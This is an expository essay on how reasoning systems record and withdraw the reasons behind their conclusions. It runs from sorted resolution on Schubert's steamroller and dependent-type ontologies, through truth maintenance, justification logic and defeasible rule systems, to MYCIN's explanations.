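Sorts can also shorten the search for a proof. The standard example is a puzzle called Schubert's steamroller. Wolves, foxes, birds, caterpillars and snails are animals, and grains are plants. Every animal likes to eat either all plants or all animals much smaller than itself that eat some plants. A fox is much smaller than a wolf, a bird is much smaller than a fox, and a caterpillar or a snail is much smaller than a bird. Wolves eat neither foxes nor grain. Birds eat caterpillars but not snails, and caterpillars and snails each eat some plants. The task is to prove that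 some animal likes to eat a grain-eating animal.

The animal is the fox. Wolves don't eat grain, so they must eat all much smaller plant-eaters. Wolves don't eat foxes, so foxes can't be plant-eaters. Foxes must therefore eat all much smaller plant-eaters too. Birds don't eat snails, which are small plant-eaters, so birds must eat all plants, including grain. The fox therefore eats the bird.

Christoph Walther solved the puzzle mechanically in 1984 and reported that no automated theorem prover had done so before. The journal version is *A mechanical solution of Schubert's steamroller by many-sorted resolution* (1985). Resolution is a proof method that works on clauses, which are lists of statements at least one of which must be true. It combines two clauses that contain opposite statements. Walther's version checks sorts as it combines clauses.

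Translating the puzzle by hand shows where the saving comes from. The figures below are arithmetic on one direct translation, not measurements of Walther's program:

| | Without sorts | With sorts |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses, including the denied conclusion | 26 | 12 |
| Alternatives in the rule about what animals eat | 8 | 4 |
| Ways to apply that rule to the eight objects below | 4,096 | 225 |
| Objects that the prover can name | unlimited | 8 |

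The eight objects are one animal of each kind, one grain, a plant that the caterpillar eats and a plant that the snail eats. The eating rule mentions two animals and two plants. Sorts reduce the number of ways to fill it in from 4,096 (8 × 8 × 8 × 8) to 225 (5 × 5 × 3 × 3). Without sorts, the prover can also apply "the plant that this caterpillar eats" to a wolf or a plant, and then to the result, without end. These extra steps never lead it to prove anything false, but they can waste a great deal of time.

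Other methods also solved the puzzle. *Automated Deduction By Theory Resolution* compares solutions with and without special procedures for some of the axioms. An Argonne problem file, *Schubert's Steamroller Puzzle* (1988), records a solution by UR-resolution, a general rule that doesn't depend on sorts. *Natural Language Based Inference Procedures Applied to Schubert's Steamroller* (Givan, McAllester and Shalaby, 1991) reports a fast procedure, modelled on natural-language syntax, that solves it in one step. The puzzle is good evidence that a prover benefits from handling facts like "foxes are animals" separately from the harder axioms, but weaker evidence that sorts are the best way to do so. A knowledge base with less taxonomy might also gain much less.

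### Is "child" a type or a claim?

Walther's wolves stay wolves. Now suppose that a school's knowledge base contains *Leo : Child*, and Leo is 17.

If a clerk suspects that Leo has lied about his age, she has no explanation to inspect, because the checker starts from the declaration *Leo : Child*. She can't write "Leo is not a child" either, because the declaration is not a statement she can negate. When Leo turns 18, the declaration doesn't change. If someone changes it to *Leo : Adult*, every term that needed Leo to be a child stops type-checking, including correct records of what he did when he was twelve.

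In the style of XΛ, one would declare Leo a person and make childhood a claim about a person on a date:

```
Leo       :  Person
Child     :  Person → Date → Collection
is_minor  :  [x:Person] [d:Date] (Under_18 x d) → (Child x d)
```

Leo's birth certificate can now support an explanation of why he was a child on 1 March 2025. That explanation remains correct after his birthday, but it has the wrong type to support a claim about 2027. With the simpler *Child : Person → Collection*, which has no date, the same explanation would still count as proof that Leo is a child when he is forty.

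By making childhood a claim, the school gives up some early checking. A question that makes sense only for children, such as which class Leo is in, no longer fails merely because of his type. The school can restore the check by requiring a reason as an argument:

```
school_class  :  [x:Person] [d:Date] (Child x d) → Class
```

But if Leo's passport and birth certificate yield two explanations, the checker has two terms for his class and no guarantee that they are equal. The same problem arises in *Common Nouns as Types* (Luo, 2012), which represents a "handsome man" as a man paired with a proof that he is handsome, so two proofs about one man would count as two handsome men. Luo's remedy is proof irrelevance, a rule that any two proofs of the same statement are equal.

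This remedy doesn't fit XΛ easily. In the syllogism, *(Man Socrates)* is a collection just as *Thing* is, and a rule that made all members of every collection equal would also make Socrates equal to Plato. Chatzikyriakidis and Luo therefore recommend a type theory that separates statements from other types. Even there, the rule erases the difference between the passport and the birth certificate, which is the kind of difference an explanation logic is meant to preserve. A designer could limit the rule to places where only the truth of a claim matters and keep distinct explanations elsewhere.

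### The case for treating nouns as types

Luo nevertheless has a good argument for making nouns types. Following the philosopher Peter Geach, he says that a noun, unlike a verb or adjective, determines when two things count as the same. If Ann flies to Rome and back, the airline has carried two passengers but only one person. Luo defines a passenger as a person together with a journey that the person made, so two passengers are equal only if both the person and the journey are equal. Defining a passenger as "a person who has made at least one journey" would count Ann only once. In the type theories he uses, every type comes with its own equality, so the count follows from the definition. He acknowledges that the idea is disputed, and that one critic, Barker, attributes such differences to how people use sentences in context.

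Chatzikyriakidis and Luo add an argument for treating nouns as types, using the sentence "John picked up and mastered three books in the library". Picking up requires a physical object, and mastering requires information. If *Book* is a subtype of both, both verbs can apply to it. If "book" is instead a predicate over things that have both aspects, "heavy book" type-checks only if every physical object also carries information, which is false of a stone, for example.

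They also try to repair negation. Their operator NOT takes a predicate meant for one type and returns a predicate that applies to any object. This lets them express "tables do not talk", although *talk* itself accepts only humans. They derived "red tables do not talk" from that sentence in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, and also checked that if John is not a human, he is not a man.

These tests show that the repair works on a few chosen sentences. Chatzikyriakidis and Luo assumed the laws of NOT instead of deriving them, and they could not state the laws for all types at once in Coq, so they repeated them for individual types. One of their examples also contains a slip that types can't catch. For "It is not the case that John is a student" they print the well-typed Coq formula *not (NOT (pr Student) John)*, which by their own definitions means that John is a student.

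The linguist Christian Retoré has suggested that, for some nouns, a system could have both a type *Man* and a predicate *man*. Chatzikyriakidis and Luo reply that the two versions must agree, so that *x* has the type exactly when the predicate is true of *x*. Enforcing this in general would make type checking as hard as deciding truth. *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications* (2023) combines types and predicates in a more limited way, treating nouns as predicates over a domain that already has a type. Weidenbach (1989), in *A Resolution Calculus with Dynamic Sort Structures and Partial Functions*, lets a prover deduce sort information while it reasons, so the author needn't fix it all beforehand.

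For Leo, the most practical compromise comes from OntoClean, a method for checking taxonomies. It separates classes that a thing belongs to for as long as it exists, such as person, from classes that it can leave, such as child or student. If only the permanent classes are types and membership in the others is stated as a claim, the system still rules out the question about the Earth, and Leo can grow up without changing type. Fonseca (2026) describes gUFO, an ontology in the web language OWL that turns OntoClean's guidelines into a classification of types. gUFO makes the same distinction between classes, but it has no explanation terms because it doesn't use dependent types.

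### Parts, wholes and ologs

Dependent types have a further use when the properties of a relation are themselves in doubt. A violinist's arm is part of the violinist, and the violinist is part of an orchestra, but the arm is not part of the orchestra. "Part of" is therefore not transitive in every sense, much as Bar-Hillel said of "at". First-order logic can assert that a particular relation is transitive, but it can't reason about relations in general. In a dependent type theory, transitivity is a claim about any relation *R*:

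```
Transitive R  =  [x:Thing] [y:Thing] [z:Thing] (R x y) → (R y z) → (R x z)
```

An author who wants to use transitivity must supply a term of the corresponding type. The definition of "component of" might provide one even if the definition of "member of" does not. *Towards Ontological Correctness of Part-whole Relations with Dependent Types* (Dapoigny and Barlatier, 2010) proposed a framework of this kind. Its authors developed the framework into K-DTT, which has a logical layer and an ontological layer that constrains what its types mean. In their description of K-DTT, Barlatier and Dapoigny (2012) remarked that few people had used type theory for knowledge representation.

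Barlatier and Dapoigny's most concrete result is a formal theory of space. *A Coq-based Axiomatization of Tarski's Mereogeometry* (2015) combines a theory of parts and wholes with Alfred Tarski's geometry of solids, which starts from regions and recovers points from spheres. It needs three axioms where earlier versions had four. Coq has verified more than a hundred theorems in the accompanying library, but this doesn't show whether a robot would reason better with it.

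*Ologs* (Spivak and Kent, 2012) offers a lighter notation based on category theory, the mathematics of objects and the arrows between them. In an olog, short for "ontology log", each box is a type with a label such as "a person", and each arrow is a function. A fact is a declaration that two paths lead to the same result. For example, going from a person to their parents and then to the woman among them gives the same result as going straight to their mother. Spivak and Kent point out that a schema in RDF, a standard format for data on the web, can't express such facts.

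Each arrow must lead from every member of its starting box to exactly one result. An arrow labelled "has" from "a person" to "a child" therefore fails, because some people have no children and others have several. But Spivak and Kent accept the arrow if its author means that each person *was once* a child. On that reading the arrow still holds for Leo after his birthday, but only because the label carries the past tense, where no program can reason about it. Spivak and Kent acknowledge that their rules ensure a sound structure, not that an olog "correctly reflects reality". They note that a reader might object to one of their ologs, which assigns a man and a woman to every marriage.

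### Recent work in Lean, and the costs

Lean is a proof assistant best known for its mathematical library. Shkotin (*Tools for modeling in first-order logic*, October 2024) asked fellow members of the Ontolog Forum whether any ontology existed in Lean. It is still hard to find one from 2025 or 2026 that covers an everyday or industrial domain, whether in Lean or in the proof assistants Rocq and Agda. The closest recent projects formalise metaphysics.

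*Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) encodes the first part of Spinoza's *Ethics* as axioms over an unspecified universe of things. To show that a proposition doesn't follow from certain axioms, it presents a small model in which the axioms hold and the proposition fails, and Lean's trusted core checks the model. An ontology builder could use the same method to check whether a missing conclusion needs another axiom. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) moves existing proofs about God's existence from the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to Lean, which verifies them independently. Lean can also list the axioms on which a theorem depends, which would expose an axiom that explains everything, as *a18* did.

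The second project also shows how hard authoring can be. In Isabelle/HOL, its method is to test a conjecture with automated provers and a model finder, which searches for counterexamples, and use the results to guide the next attempt. Lean's core includes neither kind of tool, so the port re-proves known results and records known counterexamples. People drafting a new ontology need these tools most, because their first axioms will probably be wrong.

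There are also few people to do the work. An ontology builder who knows OWL must learn a new logic and a new tool, and the two proof assistants share few users. Spivak and Kent hoped ologs would be much easier to learn than database definition languages, but acknowledged that writing a good olog takes unusual clarity of thought.

Even a well-trained author can declare the wrong types. *Logical Semantics and Commonsense Knowledge* observes that whether Sheba is a cat depends on what we know about the world. If Sheba is really a dog, every later check that uses *Sheba : Cat* will rely on a false type. Correct types don't make an axiom true either, as *a18* showed. The checker rejects any statement about the Earth running a marathon, but it accepts the axiom *[x:Person] (RunsMarathon x)*, which means that every person, including every newborn baby, runs marathons.

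## How else can a system store the reason for each claim, and withdraw it?

The axiom that everyone runs marathons is plainly false. Many everyday rules are true most of the time, and an ordinary proof system has trouble with those too. "Birds fly" is the usual example. In XΛ it could look like this:

```
Tweety          :  Thing
Tweety_is_bird  :  (Bird Tweety)
birds_fly       :  [x:Thing] (Bird x) → (Flies x)
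```

The term *(birds_fly Tweety Tweety_is_bird)* explains why Tweety flies. Suppose we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, and we add this fact and an axiom that turns any explanation of why something is a penguin into a refutation of its flying. The old term still passes the checker, because the type rules don't include a check for exceptions. The theory now contains both an explanation and a refutation of "Tweety flies", and from these we can build an explanation of any claim.

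Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. That suits mathematics, where a theorem proved last year should still hold today. But someone who concludes that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird will withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin, while still accepting that Tweety is a bird. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, because learning more can defeat its conclusions.

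Rewriting the axiom as "every bird that is not a penguin flies" doesn't help much. The system would have to prove that Tweety is not a penguin before concluding that he flies, and the axiom would still be false for ostriches, chicks and birds with broken wings.

Philosophers were writing about defeasible reasons by the 1950s. The philosopher John Pollock recounts in *Defeasible Reasoning* that AI researchers, unaware of this work, rediscovered the idea around 1980 and called it nonmonotonic logic. They needed it for the frame problem, which is how a program can work out what stays the same when something changes. In the chat at the 2019 summit, Grüninger told Grosof that defeasible reasoning about the effects of processes was one of the big problems his own ontologies had yet to tackle, as Ontolog Forum records.

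### Claims that are in or out

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system began as a master's thesis at MIT in 1978 and appeared in a journal a year later. It is a separate module from the problem solver, the program that makes the inferences. The problem solver reports each inference to the module, which records it and tracks which claims currently have support. In *Truth Maintenance*, McAllester (1990) considered this division of labour Doyle's lasting idea, more than any particular mechanism.

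Each claim has a node labeled *in* or *out*. A node can have several justifications, each with an in-list and an out-list of nodes. A justification is valid if every node on its in-list is *in* and every node on its out-list is *out*. A node is *in* if it has at least one valid justification.

Suppose a zoo keeps such a network for Tweety. It starts with these justifications:

```
node         in-list    out-list
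bird         (empty)    (empty)
exception    penguin    (empty)
flies        bird       exception
roof         flies      (empty)
```

The node *exception* means that Tweety is an exception to the rule about flying, and *roof* means that Tweety's enclosure needs a roof. The network also has the nodes *penguin* and *wrong_crate*, neither of which has a justification.

The node *bird* is in, because its justification has empty lists and so nothing can make it invalid. *Penguin* has no justification, so it is out, and this makes *exception* out as well. *Flies* is in because its justification requires *bird* to be in and *exception* to be out, and this makes *roof* in too.

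Next the keeper reads "penguin" on the crate in which Tweety arrived. The problem solver adds a justification for *penguin* with an empty in-list and *wrong_crate* on the out-list. *Wrong_crate* is out, so *penguin* comes in and brings in *exception*. Because *exception* is on the out-list of the only justification for *flies*, that justification fails and *flies* goes out. *Roof* then goes out too. *Bird* stays in, since nothing it depends on has changed.

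A week later the keeper discovers that the crate belonged to another bird. The problem solver gives *wrong_crate* a justification with two empty lists, and the labels change back:

| Node | At first | After reading the crate | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *bird* | in | in | in |
| *wrong_crate* | out | out | in |
| *penguin* | out | in | out |
| *exception* | out | in | out |
| *flies* | in | out | in |
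| *roof* | in | out | in |

The system withdrew "Tweety flies" and later restored it without deleting anything. Both times, the problem solver only added a justification. It also didn't have to infer again that the enclosure needs a roof, because that inference was still on record.

A main reason for building such systems was to save computation. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) gives a toy search problem with three yes-or-no choices. Trying every combination takes 24 time-consuming computations, and ordinary backtracking takes 14. Eight of those 14 are avoidable, and recording what each result depends on avoids most of the eight.

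The label *out* means that the system has no valid reason for the claim, not that the claim is false. To record that Tweety does not fly, the zoo would need another node. But the justification of *flies* depends on *exception* being out, so the lack of a reason for *exception* is part of the reason for *flies*, and XΛ has no term for this.

On the other hand, XΛ's checker tests whether each inference is valid, which the truth maintenance system does not do. De Kleer explains that formulas have internal structure for the problem solver but are only symbols to the truth maintenance system. If a faulty problem solver reports that Tweety flies because penguins eat fish, the system will store this justification and label nodes by it. The stored reasons are faithful, since the labels depend on them, but something outside the system has to check that each inference is valid.

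### Loops and culprits

Suppose the zoo builds roofs only over birds that fly, so someone gives *flies* a second justification with *roof* on its in-list. When the crate is marked "penguin", the first justification of *flies* fails. But if *flies* and *roof* both stayed in, each would have a valid justification from the other. Doyle's system takes both nodes out because it requires well-founded support, which means that a node's support must not lead back to the node itself.

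Other loops have no good labelling. If a node's only justification has that node on its out-list, the node should be out when it is in, and in when it is out. A loop of two such steps has two equally acceptable labellings. For example, Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he was not. If each conclusion is on the other's out-list, either can be in while the other is out. Doyle later described the principles of his own system as perhaps the first rigorous solution to such conflicts.

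A problem solver can also mark a combination of claims as contradictory. The system then uses dependency-directed backtracking. It traces the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it, which are the nodes whose current justification has a nonempty out-list. It picks one of them as the culprit and justifies a node on the culprit's out-list.

This procedure can repair the zoo's network if the author forgot to make penguins an exception but did mark *penguin* and *flies* as contradictory. If the system picks *flies* as the culprit, it supplies the missing rule by adding a justification for *exception* with *bird* and *penguin* on its in-list. But *penguin* is also an assumption, and if the system picks *penguin* as the culprit, it justifies *wrong_crate* by *flies*. The network then contains the claim that Tweety came in another bird's crate, supported only by the assumption that Tweety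 flies. Both repairs remove the contradiction, and the procedure has no way to distinguish the sensible one from the silly one.

### Labels made of assumptions

Doyle's network represents one consistent view at a time. De Kleer needed to compare rival views in his work on programs that find faults in electronic circuits. His version labels each claim with the sets of assumptions from which it follows.

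The zoo now has three assumptions. *K* is that the keeper's file, which lists Tweety as a bird, is right. *C* is that the crate is right. *N* is that Tweety is normal as far as flying goes. The problem solver supplies these justifications, in which ⊥ stands for a contradiction:

```
K              ⇒  bird
C              ⇒  penguin
penguin        ⇒  bird
bird, N        ⇒  flies
penguin, flies ⇒  ⊥
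```

The system computes a label by taking one set from the label of each premise and uniting them, in every possible combination. *Bird* follows from the file or from the crate, so its label is {K}, {C}. *Flies* also needs *N*, so it starts with {K, N}, {C, N}. The contradiction needs *penguin*, whose label is {C}, as well as *flies*, which gives {C, K, N} and {C, N}. The first of these contains the second and adds no information, so the system drops it. It records {C, N} as a *nogood*, a set of assumptions that can't all be true, and removes every set that contains a nogood from the other labels:

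```
bird      {K}, {C}
penguin   {C}
flies     {K, N}
nogood    {C, N}
```

To find out whether Tweety flies under given assumptions, the system only checks whether they include one of the sets in the label of *flies*. Under *K* and *N* he does, and under *K* and *C* the claim has no support. Switching between these sets of assumptions changes no labels, but the system doesn't determine which set is right. Doyle's out-list gave the exception priority over the rule, while a nogood only records that *C* and *N* conflict. That is often enough for fault-finding, because if each assumption is that one component works, a nogood lists components, at least one of which is broken.

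De Kleer recommends giving a justification an extra assumption from the start, so that the system can later withdraw the justification by declaring that assumption contradictory. He advises against deleting the justification itself, because the system may then have to undo nogoods that depended on it, which can affect every label.

### A million reasons for one claim

Labels can become very long. Suppose the zoo wants to know whether all the residents of an aviary are birds, and that either the keeper's file or the vet's file is enough to establish this for each resident. With two residents the label has four sets:

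```
{K1, K2}, {K1, V2}, {V1, K2}, {V1, V2}
```

No set contains another, so the system must keep all of them. Each additional resident doubles the number of sets. With twenty residents, there are 40 assumptions, 41 justifications, and 1,048,576 sets in the label.

de Kleer thought that this would rarely matter. The system was practical with a thousand assumptions, he wrote, and it takes a cleverly built problem to make it consider every possible combination. That is true of the aviary, where it considers only about a million of the roughly one trillion combinations of 40 assumptions. But a million sets are already too many for a question about twenty birds, and the example takes no cleverness to build. McAllester points out that exponential cost in both time and space arises easily, even with simple if-then rules that contain no loops.

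Provan (1988) proved a stronger result, that for almost all Boolean expressions, the time needed to find the minimal supports grows exponentially with the number of assumptions. But "almost all" counts every expression equally, and the ones engineers write may not be typical.

McAllester describes a method that needs less computation. It starts from one chosen set of premises and labels a claim true or false whenever the label follows from a single constraint. If the constraints are simple "or" statements, the method takes time at most proportional to their total size, so it can answer the question about the twenty birds quickly. With more general constraints, it misses some conclusions. For example, it can't derive Q from "if P then Q" and "if not P then Q", because neither constraint is enough by itself.

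The long labels are worth computing when someone wants all the reasons for a claim, as when diagnosing several faults at once. One reason is enough to show that a claim has support under particular assumptions.

### Formulas that contain their reasons

Justification logic makes the reason for a claim part of the formula, whereas truth maintenance stores it next to the claim. The formula *t:F* means that *t* is a reason for F. Sergei Artemov developed this kind of logic out of his work on formal proofs in the 1990s, and Melvin Fitting gave it a possible-worlds semantics.

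In justification logic, *t:F* is itself a statement, so one can deny it, writing *¬(t:F)* to say that *t* is not a reason for *F*, or give a reason for it, as in *s:(t:F)*. XΛ's *e : C* looks similar, but it is a declaration or a result of the checker and can't occur inside a statement.

Reasons are built from variables and constants. The main way to combine them is application, written with a dot. *Labeled Sequent Calculus and Countermodel Construction for Justification Logics* (2014) states its axiom as follows:

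```
s:(A → B)  →  (t:A  →  (s·t):B)
```

If *s* is a reason for "A implies B" and *t* is a reason for A, then *s·t* is a reason for B. For Tweety, let *s* be a bird book's statement that birds fly, so that *s:(Bird → Flies)*, and let *t* be the keeper's file, so that *t:Bird*. From this axiom, we get *(s·t):Flies* by using modus ponens twice. The term *s·t* shows that the conclusion depends on the book for the implication and on the file for the fact that Tweety is a bird.

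The sum of two reasons, *s+t*, is a reason for everything that either of them supports:

```
s:A → (s+t):A
t:A → (s+t):A
```

Constants stand for unanalysed reasons, usually reasons for the axioms of logic. They play the same part as named axioms in XΛ and are just as necessary. *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications* (2017) shows that without them the basic logic cannot derive any formula of the form *t:F*. The basic logic lacks the principle that whatever has a reason is true, *t:P → P*. Logicians add it when they want reasons to guarantee truth, as mathematical proofs do.

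Leaving it out is useful for Tweety. Let *r* be a reason for "if Tweety is a penguin, he doesn't fly" and *p* the writing on the crate. Then *(r·p)* is a reason for "Tweety doesn't fly", and it can stand beside *(s·t):Flies* without making the theory inconsistent. With a constant *c* for the logical law that a claim and its denial lead to ⊥, one can also derive

```
((c·(s·t))·(r·p)) : ⊥
```

This formula means that the book, the file, the penguin rule and the crate together support an absurdity. Much like a nogood, it lists everything that might be at fault. But justification logic is monotonic, so it never withdraws *(s·t):Flies*, and it provides no way to decide whether to believe the book or the crate.

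### Two reasons to believe in a barn

Ordinary modal logic writes □F for "I believe that F" or "it is known that F", and has no place for the reason. The philosophers Alvin Goldman and Saul Kripke devised an example in which this causes trouble. Henry is driving through a region full of fake barns, façades that look real from the road. None of the fakes is red. He sees a real red barn. Most people who consider the case say Henry doesn't know that the object is a barn, since a fake could easily have fooled him. But he does know that it is a red barn, because no fake would have looked like that.

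The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* sets the problem out with B for "the object is a barn" and R for "the object is red". The box stands for belief, and we judge from outside which beliefs amount to knowledge:

```
1.  □B               not knowledge
2.  □(B ∧ R)         knowledge
3.  □((B ∧ R) → B)   knowledge, since it is a law of logic
```

Knowledge should extend to whatever we deduce from what we know. Lines 2 and 3 should therefore make B known, which contradicts line 1.

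In justification logic, Henry has two separate reasons. Let *u* be his reason for thinking that he sees a barn, *v* his reason for thinking that he sees a red barn, and *a* the reason for the law of logic:

```
1.  u:B                  not knowledge
2.  v:(B ∧ R)            knowledge
3.  a:((B ∧ R) → B)      knowledge
4.  (a·v):B              knowledge, from 2 and 3
```

Lines 1 and 4 are compatible. The barn's shape alone doesn't give Henry knowledge that it is a barn, but its shape and colour together do. The modal version uses □B for both, so it can't distinguish them.

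The box also ignores differences between equivalent statements. In modal logic, anyone who believes F automatically believes "F and F". *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications* shows that in the basic justification logic, a reason for F need not itself be a reason for "F and F". Getting from one to the other takes a further step, which the term for the new reason has to include.

### Putting the reasons back

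The realization theorem makes the connection between justification logic and modal logic exact. It is easy to prove that replacing every reason in a theorem of justification logic with a box yields a theorem of modal logic. The realization theorem is the converse, which is harder to prove. As *Semirings of Evidence* (2023) explains, the boxes in any theorem of modal logic can be replaced with reasons to give a theorem of justification logic.

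Suppose we believe that Tweety is a penguin, or else we believe that he is an ostrich. In either case, we believe that he is one or the other. With P for penguin and O for ostrich, modal logic and justification logic express this as follows:

```
(□P ∨ □O)    →  □(P ∨ O)
(x:P ∨ y:O)  →  (a·x + b·y):(P ∨ O)
```

The boxes in the premise become variables, *x* and *y*, because they can stand for any reasons. The box in the conclusion becomes a term that shows how to use those reasons. In this term, *a* is a reason for "P implies P or O", and *b* is a reason for "O implies P or O". If *x* supports P, then *a·x* supports "P or O", and if *y* supports O, then *b·y* does. We don't know which case holds, so we need the sum *a·x + b·y*.

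Logicians are still proving such theorems for other logics. *Intuitionistic Justification Logic, Semantically* (2026) proves one for an intuitionistic modal logic. The proof first finds formulas that may contain superfluous "and"s and "or"s, then condenses them until they match the structure of the modal theorem.

Realization applies to laws of logic, so it doesn't recover the reason behind a particular belief. If a program has stored only □B about the barn, we can't use the theorem to find out whether the program relied on the shape alone or on the colour as well. To pass the test of faithfulness, a system has to record its reasons when it uses them.

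### When a stronger rule applies

None of the methods in justification logic would tell the zoo what to believe about Tweety. Rule systems with exceptions do, because their authors say which rule wins. Rulelog is a rule language of this kind, and ErgoAI is the software that runs it. An author can name the rules and declare that one overrides another. In simplified notation:

```
r1:  bird(x)     ⇒  flies(x)
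r2:  penguin(x)  ⇒  not flies(x)
r2 overrides r1
```

While the system's only fact about Tweety is that he is a bird, it uses *r1* to conclude "Tweety flies". Once its facts also include that he is a penguin, both rules apply and *r2* overrides *r1*.

At the January 2019 session, Grosof demonstrated this approach on Regulation W, a Federal Reserve rule that restricts a bank's dealings with its affiliates, such as other companies under the same owner. Exceptions are important in a rule like this. A bank may normally make loans, but it may not make certain loans to an affiliate, and some of those loans are exempt from that restriction.

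According to Ontolog Forum, the system encoded the regulation as rules and ontologies and decided whether a proposed transaction was prohibited. It explained each decision fully in English and gave the source of each rule, which provided an audit trail. Users could also ask what would happen if a regulation or policy changed, the kind of comparison between assumptions de Kleer wanted.

A complete explanation of why the bank must refuse a loan cites the prohibition, shows that the borrower is an affiliate, and states that no exemption applies. The third part is needed because the first two would also be true of an exempt loan. A checker can confirm it only by going through the exemptions. Doyle's out-list recorded the same kind of condition in the Tweety example.

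The explanation also depends on what "affiliate" means. During the demonstration, Berg-Cross assumed that the system knew something about affiliates, subsidiaries and the relation "controlled by". Mike Bennett, who had started a large ontology for finance, replied that such relations are based on more basic ones of ownership and control. He added that saying a system "knows" anything raises many questions, according to Ontolog Forum's chat log.

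The demonstration is evidence that a system can keep explanations while handling exceptions in a real regulation. The Forum's summary describes the automation as robust but gives no error rate and no comparison with the bank staff who do this work.

### Why penguins lose their wings

Authors don't always have to rank the rules themselves. Chama, in *Explanation for Defeasible Entailment*, uses a method called rational closure, which works out the ranking from the rules. Her example has five statements:

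- Penguins are birds.
- Robins are birds.
- Penguins do not fly.
- Birds typically fly.
- Birds typically have wings.

The method's answer to whether penguins typically have wings is no. Anyone asked to justify a yes would cite the first and last statements, and in ordinary logic those premises would be sufficient.

If "typically" meant "always", penguins would both fly and not fly, so there couldn't be any penguins. The method therefore concludes that penguins are exceptional birds. For questions about them, it discards the statements about typical birds, including the one about wings. The remaining statements give no reason to think either that penguins have wings or that they lack them, so "no" here only means that the claim doesn't follow.

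Chama's algorithm therefore first determines which statements survive the ranking, then searches only those for the smallest sets that support the conclusion. (Description logics use such minimal sets in ordinary reasoning too.) If the algorithm searched all five original statements, it would produce an argument for a conclusion that the system had rejected. The result is faithful, but it may not satisfy many users. Real penguins have wings, and a user who reads the explanation will notice that the method discarded a good rule because of a conflict over a different one. An author can then repair the knowledge base by stating that penguins have wings.

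### Explaining a change of mind

A system that withdraws a conclusion should also explain to its users why it changed its answer. Kampik and Gabbay, in *Explainable Reasoning in Face of Contradictions*, suggest that it can do this by citing the conflict between a new belief and the old ones. They propose that a system keep its earlier conclusions unless it accepts something new. The zoo's first change meets this condition, because the system stopped accepting "Tweety flies" when it accepted "Tweety is a penguin".

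Some formal methods break the rule. One example in the paper has an accepted claim and three new claims that attack each other in a circle. Suppose the accepted claim is that Tweety flies, and the new claims come from three reports. The first report says that Tweety is a penguin and that the third report is unreliable. The second says that the first is unreliable, and the third says that the second is unreliable. Under a standard method called preferred semantics, the system accepts none of the reports but still gives up the claim that Tweety flies, so it changes its answer without accepting any reason to do so. Another method, stage semantics, lets the system keep the old claim along with one of the reports.

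Even a new belief may be a poor excuse for withdrawing a claim. Kampik and Gabbay recall that the football coach José Mourinho once said he loved the Chelsea fans too much ever to join Tottenham. When he did join Tottenham, a journalist asked what had changed, and he replied that he had said it before Chelsea sacked him. Everyone in the room laughed, including Mourinho, but the answer passes the formal test because it supplies a new fact that conflicts with the old promise.

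### What the systems store and what checking costs

Systems that can withdraw conclusions have to check the steps of a proof, and also that no exception applies or that the assumptions are still consistent.

| System | What it stores | Can it withdraw a claim? | What checking costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle's truth maintenance | Justifications with in-lists and out-lists, and one label per claim | Yes, by changing labels | Little for one justification, but labelling a whole network can take a long search |
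| Assumption-based truth maintenance | Justifications, and every minimal set of assumptions behind a claim | Yes, by dropping an assumption | A quick comparison of sets, once the system has built labels that may be exponentially long |
| Justification logic | A reason inside each formula | No, but it can hold reasons for and against a claim | One pass through a finished derivation |
| Rulelog and ErgoAI | Named rules, their priorities, and proofs with sources | Yes, when a stronger rule applies | The proof itself, plus every rule that might override it |
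| Rational closure with justifications | Ranked statements, and the minimal sets that support a conclusion | Yes, when new statements change the ranking | Repeated logical tests to rank the statements, then a search for minimal sets |

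## Does a formal proof explain anything to its reader?

A system can record every rule behind a conclusion, and every exception it ruled out, and still leave its user puzzled. The builders of MYCIN discovered this when they tried to use the program for teaching. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for an infection and was one of the first programs that could answer questions about its own reasoning.

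### Asking MYCIN why

MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it tried the rules whose conclusions were about the organism's identity. When a rule depended on a fact the program didn't have, finding that fact became a new goal, and the program might ask the doctor for it. Most rules had a number that expressed how strongly the premises supported the conclusion.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the infection did not begin in hospital and the organism has the properties already established, the organism probably belongs to a certain family of bacteria. A second WHY shows that the program needs the family to identify the organism. The command HOW works in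 the other direction, from an established fact to the rule behind it. If the fact came from the doctor, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

Both commands use a tree that records each goal and the rules the program tried for it. WHY moves up the tree and HOW moves down. The program produces its English from templates, one for each of the roughly 60 basic functions used to build the rules. The answers are faithful because the program used these rules, and anyone can check them against the rule base.

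### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

William Clancey wanted to use these answers to teach medical students, through a tutoring program called GUIDON. It went badly, and Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of an article from 1983, explains why. One of MYCIN's rules was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The reason is missing. Clancey supplies it as a chain of causes:

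```
a young child takes tetracycline
   →  the drug binds to the growing bones
   →  the teeth discolour
   →  this is an undesirable change in the body
   →  don't prescribe it
```

MYCIN reached the right prescription without the three middle steps, so nobody had included them. But a student needs them to judge how strictly to follow the rule. A doctor might accept dark teeth if a child had a deadly infection that only tetracycline could treat, but the bare rule doesn't show whether the drug darkens children's teeth or stops their hearts.

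MYCIN's strategy was missing too. One rule about meningitis checks whether the patient is an alcoholic, and another checks for steroids. A student might wonder why alcoholism comes first. It does because the program tried rules in numerical order, and the numbers reflected the order in which people had typed them in. The order of the clauses within a rule did have a purpose, but the program had no record of it. For example, a rule that required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic included age only so that MYCIN wouldn't ask about a child's drinking.

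Clancey found two difficulties with putting the missing steps back. Doctors often couldn't say why their own rules were correct, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't recalling steps they normally went through. There is also no natural place to stop, since one can explain how the drug binds to bone, then the chemistry of the binding, and so on.

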